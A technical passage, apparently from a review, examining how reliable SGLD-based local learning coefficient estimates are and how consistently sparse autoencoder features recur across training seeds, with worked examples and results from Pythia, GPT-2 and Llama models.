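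R-hat is a noisy estimate when there are few chains. Suppose each chain has only about five effective draws, which corresponds to an R-hat of 1.1. If the chain means are normally distributed, two such chains will pass the 1.01 cutoff by chance about a quarter of the time, and four chains will pass about 4% of the time.

### Chains that agree before they have settled

Agreement is good evidence of convergence only if the chains started far apart. Gelman and Rubin wanted starting points more widely scattered than the target distribution, so that agreement would show the chains no longer depended on where they began. LLC chains usually all start at the trained parameters, so they agree perfectly at step 0 and can keep agreeing while they all drift away from that point.

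As an extreme case, suppose the loss in every chain rises along the same straight line. The chain means are identical, so the original R-hat is about 1, although no chain has settled. Split R-hat detects the drift because the second half of each chain has a higher mean than the first, and with four chains its value is about 2.1. An analyst who uses the original R-hat, or who only compares the final estimates from each chain, would miss the drift.

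Drift like this is common. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran SGLD on 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia 1B at 154 training snapshots, using a task of closing nested brackets. They ran two chains per estimate and saved the last 60 steps of each. In 90.5% of the 20,654 cases they checked, the average loss was higher in the second half of those steps than in the first. The chains had not reached a stable distribution, so Ji, Wang and Sun treat the results as a response to a random walk of fixed length.

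The step size causes trouble even for a chain that has settled. Take a single direction in which the combined pull of the loss and the localisation term has strength $\kappa$. The correct variance of the draws is $1/\kappa$. Solving the SGLD update for its long-run variance gives

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon\kappa/4}$$

The variance in that direction is 33% too large when $\epsilon\kappa=1$, and the chain diverges when $\epsilon\kappa$ reaches 4. Random variation in the batch gradients increases the variance further. In every chain, the excess loss in that direction is too high by the same proportion as the variance. The original 2011 version of SGLD shrinks the step size over time, which removes the error in the long run, but LLC estimates normally use a constant step. A Metropolis sampler removes the error by rejecting some of the proposed steps, but it has to compute the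 loss on the whole dataset for each proposal.

Reusing the batch losses also weakens R-hat. Some batches are harder than others, so the recorded loss varies even when the parameters barely change. This inflates the variance within chains, which lets chains that disagree more still pass. If batch noise makes that variance ten times larger, chain means can differ by about 1.4 times the true spread and still pass an R-hat threshold of 1.1. Giving every chain the same batches in the same order, as Ji and colleagues did in their SGLD runs, also makes the chains share any error the batches cause. Recording the loss on a fixed set of examples avoids the inflated variance but takes more compute.

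### Chain counts and failed tests

Most published estimates use only a few chains. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give four to eight as the usual number, with 100 to 500 steps of burn-in and 200 to 1,000 draws kept, although they used three chains in their own baseline. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran one chain per estimate so they could test more networks. With one chain, agreement can be checked only by comparing parts of that chain.

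The length of the chains is a bigger concern than their number. If the data exert no pull in some direction, each step multiplies the chain's displacement by $1-\epsilon\gamma/2$, and the localisation term needs about $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps to shrink a displacement to 37% of its size. Published settings imply that most chains stop well before then:

| Runs | Chains | Steps per chain | Steps for the localisation term to take effect |
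|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, attention heads | 2 | 160 | 6.7 million |
| Cullen and colleagues, baseline | 3 | 700 | 4,000 |
| Small transformers trained on linear regression (2025) | 8 | 4,000 | about 4 million |

The gradient soon pulls the chain back in directions where the loss rises steeply, but the chain keeps spreading in nearly flat directions for as long as it runs. The loss can therefore look steady for a thousand steps and still be far from its long-run average.

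The researchers who ran the regression transformers were unusually open about their diagnostics. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain and kept 1,500. For R-hat, they took values below 1.1 or 1.2 as a sign of convergence, which for eight chains means about 38 or 18 effective draws. They also applied the Geweke test, which subtracts the mean of the first 10% of the draws from the mean of the last 50% and divides by the standard error of the difference. A score between −2 and 2 counts as a pass, and most of their chains fell well outside that range. They judged the test too sensitive and replaced it with a relative difference:

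$$\frac{\text{mean of last 50\%}-\text{mean of first 10\%}}{\text{overall mean}}\times 100\%$$

This was below 1% for 16 of 25 snapshots and below 2% for 22.

Their case was reasonable, because the Geweke score divides by a standard error, so a chain with enough draws will fail the test over any drift, however small. For an LLC of 10,000, the natural spread of $x$ is 100, or 1%. A chain that drifted by half a percent would then fail once it had about 200 effective draws, though few people would care about an error of that size.

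The relative difference, however, depends on what the analyst divides by. If the starting loss is 2.00 and the sampled average is 2.05, a drift of 1% in the loss is about 0.02, which is 40% of the excess that determines the LLC. The analyst should therefore divide by the excess loss. A small drift over 1,500 steps is also weak evidence about a process that may need millions of steps to settle.

A chain that diverges ends in an undefined number and drops out of the average. If one of four chains diverges and an analyst reports only the agreement of the other three, the sampler looks more reliable than it is. The remaining chains may also be the ones that happened to stay where the loss was low, which would bias the estimate downwards. A report of R-hat should therefore include the number of chains that diverged.

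### Networks where the answer is known

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of accuracy because mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with nothing in between, so they can compute only what a single matrix could. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the parameters can change in many ways without changing the output.

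Hitchcock and Hoogland used these networks to test five samplers, on models with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a considerable share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step separately for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less.

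An average error of zero can be misleading because two opposite errors can cancel. A step that is too small keeps the chain near its starting point and makes the estimate too low, while a step that is too large inflates the variance and makes the estimate too high. When the true value is known, the analyst can find the step size in between at which these errors cancel, but for a real model the true value is unknown. The usual substitute is to try many step sizes and look for a range over which the estimate stays flat, as in the study of the regression transformers.

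Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why no theorem fills the gap. The published proofs that SGLD converges need the gradient to grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the distance from the minimum. In a linear network with $N$ layers the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. A loss of $w^4$ in one dimension is enough to show the danger. Without the noise and the localisation term, the update is

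$$w_{t+1}=w_t\left(1-2\epsilon n\beta\,w_t^2\right)$$

Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\epsilon n\beta)$, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began, and the chain never returns. Experiments show that SGLD often gives good estimates anyway, but Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining why as an open problem.

They then tried the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned undefined values, which made the failure obvious. Plain SGLD could return inaccurate estimates that looked plausible. Some bad estimates can be detected because the LLC at a minimum can't be negative or exceed half the number of parameters, but with 100 million parameters this only rules out values outside the range from 0 to 50 million.

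### How far the settings move the answer

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network repeatedly, changing only the sampler's localisation strength and step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude. The researchers concluded that it is hard to compare an estimate with a theoretical value, and that estimates can be compared with each other only if they use identical settings.

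Part of this variation would remain even with a perfect sampler. Ji and colleagues give the exact value of the estimate when the loss rises as a parabola in every direction. If direction $i$ has curvature $\mu_i$ and $s=n\beta/\gamma$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

When $s$ is large, the formula counts the directions that the data constrain, because each direction with $s\mu_i$ much greater than 1 contributes 1/2, however steep it is. When $s$ is small, the formula adds up curvatures, because each direction with $s\mu_i$ much less than 1 contributes $s\mu_i/2$. In that case, making $\gamma$ ten times larger makes the estimate ten times smaller.

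If a network's directions fell into two clear groups, steep and flat, the count would stay the same over a range of $s$. Deep linear networks have exactly flat directions, which may be why estimates for them can come close to the true value. Pythia 1B has no clear gap between steep and flat directions. Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures of all 144 components and evaluated the formula without running any chains. The typical component's value rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in $s$ between 10,000 and a million, and faster on either side of that range. No setting they tried gave a value that could be called *the* LLC of a component.

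Chains on this model also moved far from the trained parameters. Ji and colleagues measured the displacement for five components and the full model, at four snapshots each. At the settings of their large sweep, a chain typically ended with its weights displaced by nearly five times their normal size. For the full model at the end of training, the average loss along the chain was 10.56, compared with 1.38 for the trained model and 10.83 for guessing at random among its 50,304 tokens. When Ji and colleagues removed the loss gradient from the update, leaving only noise and the weak localisation term, the average was 11.59. The chains were therefore mostly measuring the effect of noise destroying the model.

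They repeated the test with the standard settings of the public LLC estimation software, where the localisation is stronger ($\gamma=100$) and the data have more weight ($n\beta=636$). With the smaller of two step sizes, the displacement was still about three times the normal size of the weights, and none of the 48 chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. Nearly all the estimates were negative, which is impossible at a minimum. Pythia 1B was trained on general text, so its parameters don't minimise the loss on bracket puzzles. The gradient steps could therefore push the loss below its starting value, which made the estimates negative.

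Much stronger localisation kept the chains close. Holding the weights within 5% of their normal size took a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, but at that strength the data barely influenced the chain. The draws came from the localising bell curve alone, the *prior* in Bayesian terms. Their average loss still reflects the sum of the curvatures, but an analyst could compute that sum without a sampler.

Ji and colleagues also ran a Metropolis sampler, this time to the statisticians' full standard of four chains, R-hat below 1.01 and at least 400 effective draws. In their main comparison, each chain started from its own random draw from the prior. All 288 estimates passed, a few after a longer run. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature did, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so the chains had converged on something close to the sum of curvatures.

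Across a wider range of settings, 405 of 630 comparisons passed. Failures were concentrated where $n\beta$ was very high, where the estimate would start to count directions, and at the widest radius for the feed-forward blocks, where the chains left the region in which predictions stay unchanged. In the settings that passed reliably, the draws still came almost entirely from the prior. The prior is a bell curve, which is easy to sample, so the chains agreed most readily where the data affected them least. Accepting only estimates with a low R-hat would therefore favour settings where the estimate measures little more than curvature.

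### Comparisons at fixed settings

Agreement between chains shows only that more chains with the same settings would probably give about the same number. It doesn't justify saying "this model has an LLC of 54", because other defensible settings might give 5 or 500. Most LLC research doesn't depend on the absolute number, however, because researchers compare snapshots or components at fixed settings and hope that the shared errors cancel.

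Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) make an argument of this kind in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid and tracked its regret (how far its average reward falls short of the best possible) and its estimated LLC. The agent's behaviour went through three phases. At each transition, the regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate jumped, as their theory had predicted. The argument still holds if the LLC estimates are off by any constant factor, as long as the direction and timing of the jumps are right.

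There is good evidence that rankings can stay nearly the same even when the estimates are wrong in scale. Ji and colleagues compared estimates that averaged every step of a chain with estimates that averaged only the last 60. The last-60 estimates were typically 1.9 times as large, yet the two rankings of the components had a median correlation of 0.994. In the Metropolis runs, doubling or halving the radius or the inverse temperature changed the ranking of 18 components very little, with correlations of at least 0.975.

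Cullen and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), where a network often memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. While training accuracy hardly changed, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed. This rise and fall is hard to dismiss as an error of scale. The curve is an average over 100 training seeds, and the estimates used only the training data. Total curvature followed a similar path at first, but after the network had learned the rule it rose again while the LLC estimate kept falling, so the estimate was not just a substitute for curvature in this case.

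Errors in LLC estimates cancel in a comparison only if they are the same for everything being compared, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that they aren't. Plain SGLD was accurate at ordinary minima of their linear networks and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, where the true LLC is smallest. This bias would preserve the order of the estimates but exaggerate the differences between them. A model's degeneracy changes during training, so the size of a jump in an LLC curve is less reliable than its direction.

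Whether the estimate rises or falls can also be misleading if the chains wander too far from their starting point. For the full Pythia 1B model, the loss along the chain was so high at every snapshot that it was nearly constant over training. The estimate was therefore roughly $n\beta$ times the difference between a constant and the model's own loss, so it had to rise whenever the loss fell. Across the 154 snapshots, its correlation with the negative of the loss was 0.99. The theory of stagewise learning predicts that the LLC will rise as the model improves, but this curve would have looked much the same if the theory were false. The results of Elliott and colleagues could come from real changes in complexity or partly from the same arithmetic. Checking how far the average regret along the chain lies above its starting value would help distinguish these explanations. The curve in Cullen and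 colleagues is less open to this objection because it fell while performance on the training data was already steady.

Local learning coefficient estimates for individual components of Pythia 1B held some information beyond the model's loss. Ji and colleagues compared them with the accuracy of a probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket. After they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the typical correlation over training was 0.46. For changes from one snapshot to the next, it was 0.02. The estimates therefore followed the broad course of development but not its timing, although noise from using only two chains may have hidden a weak correlation between the changes.

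Fixed settings also include choices that few papers discuss, such as the units in which the sampler measures a change to a weight. This choice affects the estimated LLC, even though Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth change of coordinates leaves the LLC itself the same. Ji and colleagues ran their Metropolis sampler once with changes measured relative to each weight matrix's typical size and once in absolute units, which also changed the overall scale of the perturbations. All 288 estimates passed the strict diagnostics both times, but the two rankings of the components had a correlation of only 0.72 on the bracket task and 0.56 on ordinary text. A claim that one component has a higher LLC than another should therefore hold in both kinds of unit, and adding chains in only one of them can't test whether it does.

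## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur when training is repeated

An LLC estimate is one number, but a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of thousands of features, some of which can recur in a second run while others don't. Paulo and Belrose measured the share that recurs, and later researchers have studied which training choices raise or lower it.

### The shares that Paulo and Belrose found

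Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of one feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens (word pieces) of the Pile, which is also Pythia's training text. Two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights shared 42% of their features, where a shared feature is one whose encoder and decoder both match. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from larger SAEs, with 131,072 features.

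The rule's cut-off is a cosine of 0.7. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, justified it in an earlier blog post by explaining that it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions match different partners. In the same post, EleutherAI reported a share of 53% for SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer and the same amount of text as those behind the 42%, so the 42% is less exact than it looks.

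Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have had no match. Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share without a match fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

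Features that were often active tended to recur in every SAE, and rarely active ones tended to appear in only one, though there were many exceptions. On average, features that recurred in more SAEs had labels that predicted their activity better, but many features found in only one SAE also had accurate labels. A single run therefore misses some features that a researcher would have found interesting.

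### How a mean of 0.80 fits with a share of 42%

Song and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that SAEs can be highly consistent with the right design and training. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, and reported a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on a language model.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. PW-MCC is a mean, so partial matches raise it, but they don't raise the share of features with a cosine above 0.7. The mean for the dictionaries in EleutherAI's post can be roughly estimated. The average cosine was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matched the same partner and 0.33 for the others. At least 53% of the features were in the first group, because a feature must be in it to count as shared, so the overall mean was between 0.54 and 0.72. Those dictionaries look much more alike by mean cosine, but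 they still fall short of 0.80. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the dictionaries and their training.

Two SAEs can also have a high mean matched cosine but activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. The mean matched cosine was 0.81, almost the same as in Song and colleagues' work. But the Jaccard index between the sets of matched features active on the same input was only 0.40, which means that the two SAEs shared about 23 of their 40 active features.

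They also proved that this can happen even if the two dictionaries are identical. For example, three features of length 1 could lie in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The middle feature is the sum of the outer two, so one encoder can describe an activation at 60 degrees with the middle feature alone and another with the outer two.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test that is closer to how researchers use features. The test is to switch off a feature in a vision model and check whether switching off its match from another sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same effect. In three settings with 640 sampled features each, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) features passed in all four other SAEs, so no single percentage describes how well SAE features recur.

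Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and two different choices of $k$ features never give the same sum. Two SAEs trained on suitable data must then learn the same dictionary. For a dictionary of $F$ features, the theorem they use asks for a set of

$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

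examples. With 4,096 features and $k=40$, this is about $10^{194}$. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct language model activations perfectly. The theorem shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary in principle, but it gives little reason to expect agreement from any actual training run.

In their experiments on artificial data, where the true features were known, TopK SAEs recovered those features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs, which discourage activity with a penalty instead of setting a fixed limit. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

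Results on artificial data depend heavily on how the data is generated. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that standard and TopK SAEs both recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.98 when there were 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. With 12,288 features, the standard SAE fell to 0.37 and TopK to 0.18, just above the chance level of about 0.16. It is unclear which setting is closer to a real language model, so neither result shows which design is better.

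### Wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared a smaller fraction of their features across runs. In EleutherAI's post, more than 30% of the features in SAEs with 131,072 features had different partners when matched by encoder and by decoder, even with no minimum cosine similarity. A higher $k$ also lowered agreement, so a fair comparison of widths has to hold $k$ constant.

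An SAE with a smaller share of recurring features can still have more of them in total, so an analyst who wants as many as possible can't choose an SAE by share alone. The 30% for Llama 3 8B is about 39,000 features and the 42% for Pythia 160M is about 13,800, although the two cases differ in more than SAE width.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model has one true list of features and that an SAE learns the most common ones first. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE recovers a feature if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. Two runs should then agree on the common features but may differ on the rare ones, much as Paulo and Belrose observed.

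Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the results were consistent with it. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components, a simpler way of finding directions in the same data, mostly had no overlap between collections, and the overlap was never above 15%.

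However, the theory assumes that a true list of features exists, and its guarantee is weak. For example, if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theory guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. The experiments show that many features recur, but not that the model uses them.

A feature's frequency may not be the only useful predictor of whether it will recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts recurrence from six statistics of a feature. Because the statistics don't depend on the model's width, researchers can fit the classifier on one model and apply it to larger ones.

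### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Reconstruction error, which researchers often use to judge an SAE's training, can stop falling long before the features stop changing. Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic. The error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. An analyst who stopped training when the error levelled off would have found little agreement between seeds and might have blamed the method.

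Liu saw the same lag in Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. On one layer of the largest model, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training, a mean best-match cosine of about 0.5. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of every width on the same amount of text, so part of the width effect may come from too little training. But the mean can stay level while the share of best-match cosines above 0.7 falls, so Liu's result doesn't rule out a real effect of width.

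Longer training may not improve every kind of agreement at the same time. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, it makes decoder directions more similar first, while agreement in activations and in functional tests lags behind.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar rise under a stricter cut-off of 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 features, the share of features with a match in another seed reached 20% after training on 200 million activations. When the SAEs instead made many passes over the same 12,288 activations, the share was 0.004%.

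How much new data an SAE needs depends on its purpose. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. The share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's rule was still low, particularly for BatchTopK, a variant that sets the limit on active features for a whole batch of inputs:

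| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK | Shared, standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures compare a small sample with a large one, so they don't measure agreement between seeds. The runs may even have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, that would almost never happen if the dictionaries had started independently.

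### Agreement left over from the starting weights

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compares two SAEs that started from the same weights but were trained on the same data in a different order. Their overlap was complete before training and fell to 30% by the end, while the overlap between SAEs with different starting weights rose to 20%. This doesn't show that data order matters less than starting weights, because some of the 30% may be left over from the identical start.

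The same problem affects published SAEs. The developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. An earlier team had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the team's good results depended on the shared seed.

Archetypal SAEs build each feature from combinations of real activations, and their developers reported high stability. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that stability follows from a fixed starting point, which makes the distance between dictionaries from different runs zero before training. A fixed starting point helps others reproduce a dictionary, but it provides no evidence that other starting points would lead to the same features.

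Interventions during training can also temporarily increase agreement between runs. Some training programs restart features that have stopped being active. When Liu used this technique, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without it. Someone who compared seeds only at epoch 10 would have concluded that the technique greatly improves agreement.

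### Designs that aim for more agreement

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the training objective, which Jedryszek and Crook did for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. The share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also shrank the weights of about 90% of the features to zero, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features in one SAE. If 35% of those were shared, the number of shared features rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the increase in their percentage.

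Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from a smaller dictionary. Training an SAE of about 1,700 features without the penalty would test this, but they left that comparison for later work.

They also reported better *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its text towards a topic. The success rate rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13.0% with the penalty, but these rates include only features with a valid label. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the SAE with the penalty. Counting the unlabelled features as failures would lower the second rate to 8.0%, so most of the improvement depends on leaving them out.

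Nelson and colleagues tried to remove the causes of disagreement directly. They made three changes to TopK, one on top of another:

1. They allowed negative activations, so that a single feature can represent both a direction and its opposite.
2. They added a penalty that keeps features likely to be active together close to right angles, which makes it harder to describe the same activation in two ways.
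3. They replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its choice of features five times.

On artificial data with independent random features, all three changes together raised the mean cosine between dictionaries from 0.61 to nearly 1. On Pythia 160M, the results were quite different:

| Design | Mean matched cosine | Jaccard index of active features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 |
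| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative activations was the only change that improved both measures on Pythia. It raised the number of active features in common from about 23 to about 31 out of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. The full design had the best reconstruction and the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is finding the best solution during training. By their theorem, dictionaries must be close if reconstruction is good enough and the other conditions hold, but the error on real activations is still far from zero.

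Choi and colleagues also focus on the encoder. An ordinary encoder has to estimate the active features in one step, and a bad estimate pushes the dictionary in the wrong direction. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the small set of features that best reconstructs the activation under the current dictionary. It then recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty would make them too small. It updates the dictionary using these values and repeats these steps. Another penalty discourages features that are active on the same input from being near-copies of each other.

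Choi and colleagues compared the method with six SAE designs on two vision models and two language models, using three seeds per setting. Its mean matched cosine was 0.84, 17.6% above the average of the six designs but only 1.9% above the best. The correlation between matched features' activations was 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the best. The method therefore improves agreement mainly on when features are active, and much less on their directions. No competing design was strong on both measures, so the method is more attractive than the 1.9% gain alone suggests.

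Their tests of the method's parts show why a consistency score needs a check for duplicates. On the vision model CLIP, the version without the penalty on near-copies had a mean cosine of 0.85, higher than the complete method's 0.78. But 5,564 of its 12,288 features were duplicates, compared with one for the complete method. Duplicates make a dictionary easier to match because a feature can have several possible close matches.

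The search makes training slower. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and dictionaries of up to 12,288 features, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold for SAEs like those trained on Llama 3 8B, where agreement was lowest.

### Noise in the scores attached to features

Researchers use scores to decide which SAE design is better and which features are worth studying. These scores vary randomly even when the SAE stays the same.

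SAEBench is a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran its tests five times with new seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE. If the five scores have a standard deviation $s$, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

$$2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The noise varied widely between tests:

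| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features tied to one category and measures whether this degrades the probe for that category more than the others. At this setting, a single comparison between two SAEs would be informative only if one scored almost twice as high as the other.

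Retraining the SAEs adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence. On several of the others, a different variant came out best with each seed. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen by chance 37.5% of the time on any given score. A researcher who trained each variant only once could easily have reported a winner that would have changed with another seed.

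Automatic interpretation appears reliable in the table, where the figure is an average over many features. To score a single feature, one language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a label, and another uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated this scoring for about 250 features from each of two language models, changing the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels or the wording of the labels.

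For Pythia 160M, the intraclass correlation of *detection*, a common version of the score, was 0.82 when only the wording changed and 0.75 when another model wrote the labels. With a new random draw of examples, it fell to 0.18, and the correlation for *simulation*, in which a model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, was about zero. These low correlations may be partly because the features' true scores were close together. Either way, on three of the four scores tested, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance.

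Mean detection on Pythia barely changed, staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of texts. Both findings can hold because independent changes in individual scores largely cancel out in the average, so a stable average is no evidence that the individual scores are stable. If chance moved each feature's score by 0.1 independently, the mean of 250 features would move by only about 0.006.

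These choices also mattered more than the SAE's design. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the total variance and the design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in how researchers scored the features. Part of the variation between collections of texts may be real, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that explanation doesn't apply to a new draw from the same collection.

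This noise should have little effect on Paulo and Belrose's finding that recurring features have better labels on average, because the finding pools thousands of features. Some of the contrast in their examples of unmatched pairs is probably luck, because they selected those pairs for a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other.

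## What it means when a feature does not recur

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about a third of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others. It is tempting to conclude that those features were never really in the model. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model has one correct list of features, and each feature is a single direction.
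2. A well-trained SAE finds every feature on the list.
3. If no single feature in a second SAE points in nearly the same direction, the second SAE has not found the feature.

If all three are true, a feature that disappears on retraining is noise from the starting weights. But if SAEs miss some features, the second run may just have missed this one. And if several ways of dividing up the same activations are equally good, both runs may be right. Nelson and colleagues reject that last possibility, writing that two SAEs with different candidate mechanisms "surely cannot both be correct". They acknowledge that this assumes the model has one true mechanism.

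### One plane, two sets of features

Suppose a model stores hue as a direction in a plane, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Run A learns these three directions as its features. Run B learns yellow (60 degrees), cyan (180) and magenta (300). Activations can't be negative, but every hue lies between two neighbouring features, so a sum of positive multiples of those two reproduces it. Run A represents yellow as red plus green,

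$$(1,\,0)+\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)=\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

and run B represents red as yellow plus magenta. Both runs reconstruct every hue exactly. If the hues are spread evenly, they also use equally many active features and the same total activation on average, so training has no reason to prefer either. But the highest cosine between a feature of run A and one of run B is 0.5, so at the usual cut-off of 0.7 they have nothing in common.

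Comparing the planes gives the opposite result. If $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by run A's features, the share of run B's features $b_j$ that this space captures is

$$\frac{\sum_j\|Pb_j\|^2}{\sum_j\|b_j\|^2}$$

which is 1 here. A random space of $r$ dimensions would capture $r/d$ on average, or 0.3% for a plane in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

A dictionary is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, apart from the order and sign of its features. The usual condition uses the *spark*, the smallest number of features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if every input uses at most $m$ features, a spark above $2m$ guarantees that each input has only one description. Red, green and blue sum to zero in the example, so the spark is 3, but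 with two active features the condition requires a spark above 4. For an SAE with 64 active features, every set of 128 features must be independent, and three features in one plane would violate this.

The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use also relies on this kind of condition. Peng and colleagues prove more broadly that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. Their theory assumes well-separated single directions, so it doesn't cover the hue example. They acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against that assumption.

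### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. Every run used the same data order, so only the starting weights differed. They used one SAE as the reference and treated the other 95 as reruns.

The average recurrence probability was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were *stable*, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5%. The remaining 40% or so fell between the two, and must average a little over 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75.

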